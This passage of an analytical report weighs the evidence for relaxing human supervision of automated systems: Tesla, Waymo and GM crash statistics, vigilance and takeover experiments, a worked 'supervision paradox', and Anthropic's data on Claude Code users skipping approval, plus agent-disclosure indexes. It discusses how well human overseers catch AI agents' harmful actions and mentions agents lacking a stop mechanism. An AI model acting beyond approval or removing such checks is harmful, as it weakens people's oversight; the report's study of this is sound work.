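Tesla later removed the monitors outside the Bay Area. Unmonitored rides began in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026) reports that Tesla said in July its cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Those miles were a small part of the 2.5 million that paying customers had travelled, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026).

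Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reported that the total passed one million on 3 September. On the same day, Tesla began public rides in the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. By the end of September the total was close to two million, according to ABC Color's *Tesla reduce un 19,5 % su beneficio hasta septiembre* (2026).

Tesla did not say what makes an incident notable. Even taken at face value, the July record was limited evidence for expanding so fast. By the rule of three, 380,000 miles without a notable incident were still consistent with an average of about five over the next 620,000 miles. The fleet covered that distance in roughly six weeks, while Tesla was also adding cities and a new vehicle.

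Tesla kept other limits in place. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) describes small zones covering parts of cities, where the cars mainly use low-speed routes and mostly avoid highways. In early September the service ran only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. These restrictions reduce risk, but they mean the 2 million miles provide little evidence about fast roads or the hours after midnight. MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) reports plans for round-the-clock service, faster roads and more kinds of weather, each of which is a new stage.

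The Cybercab also needs its own evidence, because nobody inside can steer or brake. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes in the vehicle's first two months. When Tesla reached one million unsupervised miles, it had not said how many were in Cybercabs, and without that mileage we cannot calculate the Cybercab's crash rate.

Remote operators still provide some supervision. Motorhead counts five of their interventions in the latest federal crash reports and argues that these cast doubt on Tesla's claim to have reached Level 4. Under SAE's distinction, that depends on whether the operators steered the cars or only gave instructions that the software carried out.

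### Experiments on the supervisor

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the weakness of human supervision in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator whatever is too difficult to automate. The operator then gets little practice at running the plant but has to take over when something unusual happens. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening.

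Studies of drivers show that attention also declines over longer periods. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Half drove a Volvo that could steer itself within its lane as well as control its speed. By the end, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The Volvo group had only ten drivers, and the study measured behaviour rather than crashes, but the change within a month suggests that a short test drive overstates how well owners will supervise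 the car.

Other experiments measure how long people take to resume control after the car alerts them. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph, with no danger present. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control, and generally longer if they had been reading. At that speed, a car travels half a mile in 26 seconds. The slowest drivers matter more than the average because a Level 3 system has to keep the car safe until they respond.

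*Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. People responded more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone, and faster when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Participants in many laboratory studies therefore probably responded faster than an owner would to the first takeover request in months. These experiments also tested handovers with a warning, whereas a Level 2 system may make a mistake without giving one.

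### The supervision paradox

A car can become less safe overall as its software improves if the driver relaxes enough. Suppose a car needs help every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99.9% of those cases. The driver misses one case in 1,000, so the car fails once every million miles. If engineers improve the software until it needs help only every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches 98%, the driver misses one case in 50. The car then fails once every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before, even though it needs help a tenth as often.

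In general,

failures per mile = needs for help per mile × share of needs the driver misses

An improvement makes the combination safer only if the need to intervene becomes rarer by a larger factor than the driver's miss rate grows. Here the need became ten times rarer, but the driver missed 20 times as large a share of cases. Had the driver still caught more than 99% of them, the new version would have been safer. Whether the paradox occurs therefore depends on how quickly the driver's attention declines.

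The problem also disappears if the system becomes good enough, because at worst a driver misses every case. The figures in the last two rows of the table are assumptions that continue the example.

| Miles between needs for help | Share the driver catches | Miles between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 98% | 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 80% | 500,000 |
| 1 million | 0% | 1 million |

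In this example, the software has to improve a thousandfold before the car is as safe with an inattentive driver as it was at the start with an attentive one. Until then, the driver intervenes less often after each improvement, but the car is less safe than it was at the start. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month would have to intervene about once a month with the first version and about once every ten months after the first improvement. That driver could easily conclude that watching is unnecessary.

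A company can avoid this region by keeping the supervisors attentive or by limiting the system to conditions in which it rarely needs them. Professional safety drivers can stay attentive by working short shifts or in pairs, but owners supervising their own cars can't use these arrangements.

### Cameras and alerts

Carmakers reply that a camera can detect when drivers look away, and alerts can bring their attention back. Such systems do change behaviour. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot, an earlier Level 2 system, and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within seconds, and let fewer warnings escalate as they gained experience. But they also learned when to expect a warning, and did other things in between. The car measured attention mainly by the force of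 the driver's hands on the steering wheel, so a camera that tracks the eyes should be harder to get around.

An alert driver may still fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track. The car drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road, and the automation did not respond. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Explaining the system's limits beforehand did not prevent this. Many evidently expected the car to deal with the object and waited too long.

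A camera can't detect that expectation, so the experiment raises the most serious objection to relying on monitoring. Monitoring is still useful, because a driver who is looking at the road can at least react, unlike one who is reading a message. Many cars on sale have also lacked good monitoring. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and graded 11 of them poor and only one acceptable.

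These trials also cannot show that supervisors catch enough mistakes. Even if all 76 drivers in an experiment avoided the object, the true miss rate could still be almost 4%, and the outcome in the example above depends on whether it is 0.1% or 2%. Showing that drivers miss fewer than one case in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a miss. If the system needs help once every 10,000 miles, that would require about 30 million miles of driving, and engineers would have to identify every case correctly.

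It is easier to test whether human supervisors catch mistakes when a developer can plant those mistakes safely. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. A developer can similarly add commands that would normally be harmful, but are safe in the test, to an AI agent's requests for approval, a task that researchers have already studied with 1,053 testers. Developers can't test car owners this way on public roads, because they can't safely put a fake pedestrian in front of a car.

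## Crash records of systems in public use

After release, analysts can compare a system's crash rate with a human baseline. The result depends heavily on the baseline. The same crash record can show a threefold or a ninefold advantage, depending on which of two plausible baselines they use.

### Matching the human baseline to the fleet

Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers are comparable only if both count the same thing. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. Waymo explains on its safety data page that using the rate of crashes instead can make a fleet look up to twice as dangerous as it is.

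The human baseline also has to come from similar roads. Waymo takes its baseline from police records in the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the traffic figures it uses are annual averages.

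Finding a definition of a crash that treats robotaxis and human drivers equally is harder. A robotaxi's sensors record contacts that a person would never report. In 41% of the collisions in Waymo's federal reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. People don't tell the police about roughly a third of injury crashes and more than half of crashes that only damage property. Analysts can add an estimate of the unreported human crashes, exclude robotaxi crashes that nobody would have reported, or compare only serious crashes, which people nearly always report. When Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers on all crashes that caused any damage or injury, they could not tell which did better because the human crash rate was too uncertain.

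Waymo focuses on three categories of crash: those with any reported injury, those in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle, and those with a serious injury or death. Records of human drivers' crashes are more complete for the more severe categories, but those crashes are so rare that a fleet must drive many more miles to show a difference from human drivers.

### The federal crash-reporting order

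Waymo's crash counts come from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. A company must report a crash if automation above Level 1 was engaged within 30 seconds of it. For highly automated vehicles, early versions of the order covered almost any physical contact. The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, added minimum amounts of property damage, close to the amounts (typically $1,000) at which human drivers must report a crash to the police. Crashes with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment must still be reported whatever the damage.

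Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, judged that 78% of 736 crashes from before the reporting rules changed in June 2025 were too minor for a reasonable person to report. A fall in reports after the change would therefore not show that the vehicles had become safer.

The order does not require companies to report mileage, so the federal files show how many crashes a company such as Zoox has reported, but not its crash rate. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, while other operators release limited figures or none. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and place, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately.

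The files also need extensive cleaning. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reduced 3,773 filings to 2,668 separate incidents. Waymo recorded its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise recorded a remote one, so searching the 2021–2024 data for crashes with "none" as the operator finds 455 from Waymo and one from another company. Towing is a poor guide to severity. Tow trucks removed only the automated vehicle in 791 crashes, but the other party's vehicle in 159, because companies collect any car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage.

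### Waymo's 271 million driverless miles

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. It includes crashes in which another road user or object touched a Waymo car that was not parked, regardless of fault. Waymo's charts show confidence intervals as bars, and the intervals below are calculated from the crash counts, treating the human rate as exact.

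| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance can't explain reductions this large. The results also point the same way in all five metropolitan areas.

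| Area | Driverless miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |

The human crash rate varies more than threefold between areas, while Waymo's varies much less. The 90% reduction in San Francisco is therefore due more to the high human rate there than to unusually good driving by Waymo, whose own crash rate was lower in Phoenix.

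Intersections account for the largest share of the improvement. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, against 404 expected, a 96% reduction. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, found the same reduction over 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48% and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Software has less control over these, because the car in front can do little if the driver behind doesn't brake.

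In September 2026 Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the difference between the 1,024 injury crashes expected and the 183 that happened, so it depends on how the expected number is estimated. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without that correction, the expected number falls to about 696 and the reduction to 74%. The reduction is still large, but the estimated number of prevented injury crashes drops by more than 300.

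Waymo's employees produced the comparison and wrote the peer-reviewed papers behind its method. Outsiders can repeat the calculation from public crash reports, but only Waymo supplies the mileage. The mileage total also combines every version of Waymo's software, so it is weaker evidence about the latest one. Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only if no one died over those miles.

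The human baseline for Waymo's crash rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The comparison therefore shows how crash rates change when Waymo's cars replace average drivers, but not whether the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Calculating a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers would require their total mileage, which nobody records.

### Two checks from the insurance industry

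Teoh and colleagues at the insurer-funded IIHS used a different method. They read the written account of each crash reported between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, ignoring the cost of the sensors. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they counted 64 such Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

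Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, although that difference could be due to chance. Waymo had only three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether its rate was better or worse than the human one. The true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

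The two studies use very different baselines for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap, because without it the figure would still be about 4.6. Much of the rest is probably because IIHS averaged the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo weighted its baseline towards the districts its cars use most. If those districts are as dangerous as Waymo's data suggest, the IIHS baseline is too low, and the 35% figure understates Waymo's advantage in the city.

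The companies write the crash accounts that IIHS read, and they leave out details. Jang used a language model to code the same kind of reports and found 512 incidents in which a data field listed a police agency. In at least 237 of them, the written account did not mention the police. Teoh and colleagues checked for this problem and found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had excluded as too minor, and no such signs in many of the crashes they had counted. If they had selected crashes by police involvement alone, the total for all companies would have been about 180 instead of 159, too small a change to overturn the result.

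Robotaxis also often travel empty, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. Waymo's car was empty in 31 of its 64 crashes. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash causes an injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag crashes have fallen about as much as its injury crashes. This suggests that empty cars explain little of the overall reduction in injury crashes.

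The other check uses insurance claims. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles with the reinsurer Swiss Re's data on human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than expected from human drivers. Human Progress gives the counts as nine property claims and two injury claims, against 78 and 26 expected. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison included only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which usually have more safety equipment.

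Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police, but they arise mainly when someone holds Waymo responsible, so they miss many crashes that other drivers cause. Both injury claims were still open, and because there were only two, the true reduction in such claims could be from about 72% to 99%. Waymo employees co-wrote the study. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also points out that an earlier study by the two companies had to estimate the insured drivers' annual mileage, possibly inaccurately.

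### Tesla's ninefold and threefold advantages

In October 2026 Tesla updated its North American safety report on FSD (Supervised). According to the French news site Tesla Mag, cars using the system traveled 9.48 billion miles in 12 months and had 1,579 major collisions, meaning crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint such as a seat-belt tensioner.

| Driving | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage |
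|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD engaged | 6.01 million | – |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2.03 million | 3.0 times |
| Tesla driven by hand, without them | 0.85 million | 7.1 times |
| Estimated US average | 0.66 million | 9.1 times |

Tesla advertises that cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD) travel nine times as far between major collisions as the average American car. But Teslas driven manually with features such as emergency braking already travel three times as far, so only the remaining threefold difference could be due to FSD.

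The gap between hand-driven Teslas and the average car has several possible causes. Koopman notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla's US average represents cars more than 12 years old. Age probably explains only a small part of the gap, because the Swiss Re results imply that cars from 2018 to 2021 produce roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than the average car, whereas Tesla reports about a third as many collisions for its hand-driven cars. Tesla's owners may also be more careful or drive on safer roads. The measurements also differ, because Tesla detects its own collisions electronically but estimates the national figure from government statistics.

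Comparing Teslas on FSD with Teslas driven manually removes many of these differences, but drivers still choose when to use FSD. Suppose a car has one major collision per 4 million miles on highways and one per million in towns, whether FSD or a person is driving. If 60% of FSD miles and 30% of manual miles are on highways, FSD will average 1.8 million miles between collisions and manual driving 1.3 million. FSD's average would be about 40% higher only because more of its miles were on highways.

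Tesla's own figures suggest that the mix of roads affects the comparison. A threefold advantage means 66% fewer collisions per mile. Tesla has also published 2025 results by road type in an evidence dashboard, and EVwire reports the reductions in major collisions as 45% on highways, 69% on main roads, 50% on urban roads and 40% on local streets. Three of the four are well below 66%, although the periods differ. Separating the results by road type still doesn't account for weather, time of day, or drivers who switch FSD off before a difficult junction.

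Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before impact, so the company can't blame a driver who grabbed the wheel at the last moment. But if FSD gets into a dangerous situation and the driver takes control six seconds before the crash, the collision counts as manual driving. This lowers FSD's recorded crash rate and raises the manual-driving rate it is compared with. A car can also hit a pedestrian without setting off an airbag, so a count of major collisions based on airbag deployment is weak evidence of how safe the system is for people outside the car.

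The collision rate seems to be improving. In February 2026, Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million miles. City driving made up a growing share of FSD's miles over this period, so easier roads probably don't explain the improvement. The cause could be better software, newer cars or more experienced drivers.

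### Why a supervised record can't justify removing the driver

Drivers were supervising throughout Tesla's 9.48 billion miles, so the reported rate of one major collision every 6 million miles reflects the drivers and the software together. The same rate is possible whether the software alone is safe or dangerous. If the drivers prevented 90% of the major collisions that the software would have had alone, there would be one every 600,000 miles without them, slightly worse than the US average that Tesla reports. If they prevented 99%, there would be one every 60,000 miles, and if they prevented none, one every 6 million.

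More supervised miles would make the combined rate more precise but would not show which case is true. For that, Tesla would need to show what happened, or would have happened, when drivers took over, or collect miles without drivers. Its robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September. Even if they had no major collisions, by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as one per 670,000 miles, about the same as Tesla's figure for the US average.

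Nobody in Waymo's driverless cars can take over, so their crash record doesn't depend on a driver's interventions. Remote staff can still advise the software, so the record supports continued operation only with that help in place.

### Partial automation beyond emergency braking

Most new cars have emergency braking, which roughly halves the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, according to Waymo's summary of the research. A fair test of whether supervised automation makes driving safer therefore compares cars that have emergency braking with cars that also have partial automation. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published such studies of Nissan and BMW models and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond what the other safety features achieved.

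This null result and Tesla's threefold advantage come from different methods. The insurance researchers compared cars with and without the feature, counting crashes whether or not it was switched on, while Tesla compares miles with FSD on and off. The researchers' method keeps a feature from looking safer just because drivers use it on safer roads, but it also makes a real benefit harder to detect. If drivers use a feature on trips that account for 10% of their crashes, and it prevents half of those, their total falls by only 5%. The Nissan and BMW systems were also much simpler than FSD. FSD may therefore reduce crashes, but Tesla's comparison can't establish by how much, because drivers choose when to switch it on.

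GM says that drivers have covered more than 700 million miles with Super Cruise, also a Level 2 system, with "zero reported crashes attributed to the system". This claim covers only crashes attributed to the system, so it does not mean that no car crashed while using it. At the rate Tesla reports for FSD, the same distance would include about 117 major collisions. Super Cruise works mainly on highways, where crashes are rarer, but no crashes at all in 700 million miles would still be extraordinary.

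Counting only crashes "attributed" to Super Cruise can leave out crashes that another driver caused, as well as those where Super Cruise made a mistake and its own driver failed to correct it. At Level 2, correcting mistakes is the driver's job, so a company can attribute almost any crash to the driver. GM does not say in its announcement who decided which crashes to attribute to the system, or by what rule. A count of all crashes in which the system was active shortly beforehand, regardless of blame, would allow a comparison with other cars.

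Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard reports more than 793,000 miles of testing by its engineering fleet in eight European countries, with no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". Even with no collisions of any kind, that distance would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one per 264,000 miles. That is not enough to show that the system does as well as Tesla's manually driven cars in North America, which have a minor collision about once every 685,000 miles.

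## How the spread of partial autonomy is measured

The total harm a system does depends on its crash or error rate, how many miles it drives or tasks it performs, and how many of those a person checks. The last two can change quickly without a new release, as more people start using a feature and existing users give it more freedom.

Suppose 10,000 people each run ten sessions a week with a coding agent and let it work without approval in 20% of them. That makes 20,000 unapproved sessions a week. A year later the software is the same, but the agent has twice as many users and they skip approval in 40% of sessions. Unapproved sessions have quadrupled to 80,000 a week, although total sessions have only doubled to 200,000. If one unapproved session in 10,000 causes serious damage, the expected number of damaging sessions rises from two a week to eight.

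In general,

unapproved actions = users × sessions per user × share of sessions without approval × actions per session

The factors multiply, so if sessions also became twice as long, the number of unapproved actions would grow eightfold. A developer who had used the rule of three to limit the size of a stage could exceed that limit without deciding to begin a new stage.

The average share of sessions run without approval can fall while the number of such sessions grows. Suppose 100 experienced users, who skip approval in 40% of their sessions, are joined by 300 newcomers, who skip it in 20%. If everyone runs one session a day, the average drops from 40% to 25%, but unapproved sessions rise from 40 to 100 a day.

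### Anthropic's study of agent use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates several of these quantities using records from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, the researchers could follow a session from start to finish. The public API, through which other companies' software uses Anthropic's models, covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably join their requests into sessions. For the API, the researchers therefore analysed single tool calls, such as running one command or sending one email.

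Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then declined somewhat, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. Anthropic suggests that newcomers and a return to ordinary work after the holidays may explain the decline.

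Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, but users can turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned it on in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

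That explanation is plausible, but others also fit the data. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to skip approval from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Because both figures are averages, they do not show that the people who skip approval are the ones who interrupt.

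In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing harm was not among the five most common reasons, although some corrections may have prevented it. A higher interruption rate is therefore weak evidence that users would catch a dangerous action.

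*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers use an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. In Claude Code, each user can make that decision alone. Even a user who has watched 750 sessions without a serious error can be 95% confident only that the rate of serious errors is no higher than one in 250 sessions.

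Anthropic's researchers had Claude score 998,481 API tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Most groups scored low on risk. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, but the number of such calls will grow with total use even if the percentage stays the same.

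People seemed to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex. Anthropic thinks approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. Programmers can usually test code before releasing it, so supervision habits that work for them may fail in medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

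### Whether permission lags behind capability

Anthropic thinks models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It compares the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because turn length measures how long the agent runs, while METR's estimate is based on how long the task takes a person. An agent that does five hours of human work in 40 minutes would show no overhang. A 50% success rate is also far too low for many unsupervised jobs.

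The steady rise in turn length is better evidence. If new models were the main cause, turn length should have jumped at each release, and it did not. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People could evidently give the agent more freedom and still get useful work. But the study did not measure any resulting harm, so it cannot show that the extra freedom was safe.

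Some of the gap is also deliberate. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that can run a whole data-repair workflow by itself, but its owners keep a person supervising it because the wrong repair could corrupt data that other systems use. Capability tests do not detect decisions to keep a supervisor, and Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

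Anthropic could study only its own models, and it used Claude to label the calls. Privacy rules kept the researchers from checking most of the underlying records by hand. In the records they did check, Claude had sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share of supervised calls is probably lower than 73%. The figure could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review work after it leaves the API. The researchers could not tell whether a cryptocurrency trade was real or part of a test, and they believe many of the most alarming calls were security evaluations. To protect privacy, they also left out groups with too few calls or customers, which may have removed rare and dangerous uses.

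Anthropic argues from these findings that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in avoiding that friction. Its data show that many users abandon step-by-step approval, but the argument depends on how the damage done under approval compares with the damage done under monitoring, which the study did not measure.

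Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions run by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users average 20 hours a week with the tool. It also found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

### Vehicles, miles and territory

Carmakers publish figures for vehicles, miles and approved roads, and each can grow without the others. GM had more than 500,000 Super Cruise customers in October 2025. Its *Q4 2025 Letter to Shareholders* (2026) reports more than 620,000 subscribers, up nearly 80% in a year. GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) lists nearly 750,000 enabled vehicles by August 2026. Two months later, chief executive Mary Barra cited one million equipped vehicles, according to Observer's *Mary Barra Pushes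 GM into A.I. and Autonomous Driving* (2026).

The last increase is probably due more to a different definition than to 250,000 new users. A car can have the equipment without an active subscription. Soha's *Góc trộm vía* (2025) reported that only about 40% of owners whose free trial ended in the third quarter of 2025 paid to continue. At that time the system worked on more than 1.2 million km (about 750,000 miles) of road in the United States and Canada.

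Miles driven with the feature on measure exposure more closely. Drivers had covered more than 700 million miles with Super Cruise by October 2025 and more than one billion by August 2026, which works out to roughly 50 miles per vehicle a month between those dates. Truck sales could soon raise the total without any new capability. Asianet Newsable's *GM Stock Drops 5% Despite Q3 Earnings Beat* (2026) reports that Barra expects the share of GM's trucks with Super Cruise to grow four to five times in 2027, because it will be standard on the more expensive versions of two new models. Some of those buyers will not have chosen the feature, and they may use it less carefully than people who did.

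Tesla's total is much larger. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026) reports that owners drove about 6 million miles with FSD in 2021, 670 million in 2023 and 4.25 billion in 2025. Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* reported that the cumulative total reached 18 billion miles in late November 2026, about 40% of them in cities. That implies about 10.7 billion miles so far in 2026, two and a half times the 2025 total.

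Part of the increase in miles comes from growth in the number of customers. Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026) reports that active subscriptions rose 67% in a year to 1.75 million, and that over 75% of new Teslas delivered in North America came with FSD, up from 55% a quarter earlier. Miles have grown faster than subscriptions, which suggests that the average customer also uses the system more, although free trials add miles too.

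Between Tesla's February and October reports, which cover overlapping 12-month periods, the rate of major collisions with FSD fell by about 12%, but the number nearly doubled because drivers covered more than twice the distance. Total crashes could still have fallen if people would otherwise have driven those miles by hand and crashed more often. People planning emergency services or recalls need the count as well as the rate.

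The number of countries that have approved a system shows how many sets of roads and traffic rules it has to cope with. The Netherlands approved FSD in April 2026 (The Standard, *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows*, 2026), and ten more European countries had done so by mid-November (Herger, *Tesla FSD Now Permitted in 11 European Countries*, 2026). European customers had driven 102 million km by the start of September (Alvarez, *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, 2026) and more than 160 million km by October (Tesla Mag, *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct*, 2026). The October figure is about 1% of the distance covered in North America in a year. Tesla has therefore widened its operating conditions considerably while collecting relatively little evidence about the new ones.

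None of these figures measures how much freedom drivers give the car. The 18 billion miles include every version of the software and every journey on which the driver had to take over. If Tesla relaxes its attention checks, as it did with version 15, drivers can look away for longer without changing the mileage, the number of subscriptions or the SAE level.

The definition of an autonomous mile can also change between announcements. On 24 November Tesla's count of robotaxi miles without a safety monitor passed 6 million. Eight days later the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether this included supervised rides or earlier testing. The unmonitored fleet had been adding about half a million miles a week, so the two totals almost certainly measure different things.

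### Disclosure by agent developers

Even basic facts about what an AI agent may do are often hard to find. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents available by the end of 2025. They recorded 45 facts about each, including its autonomy, approval requirements and safety testing, and asked the developers for corrections. They did not test the agents.

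The 2025 AI Agent Index rated 30 agents on Feng and colleagues' five-level autonomy scale. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3. Browser agents reached level 4, where the user approves actions, and level 5, where the user only observes. Business agents often worked at levels 3 to 5 once a company had set them up, because an incoming email or a database change could start them without a user's request. Four of the agents could act on their own but had no documented way for a user to stop them.

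Developers had published nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries. They disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. The gaps were largest where autonomy was high, with 66% of safety entries empty for business agents and 60% for browser agents, compared with 44% for chat assistants. An empty entry does not mean that a company did no testing, but customers have less evidence for choosing a browser agent than for choosing a chatbot, although the browser agent can do more damage unattended.

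*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had found similarly limited safety information a year earlier. The two editions used different selection rules, so their counts cannot show whether disclosure has improved. Both count each product once, regardless of how many users it has, so neither measures exposure.

### Business surveys and the banks' new limits

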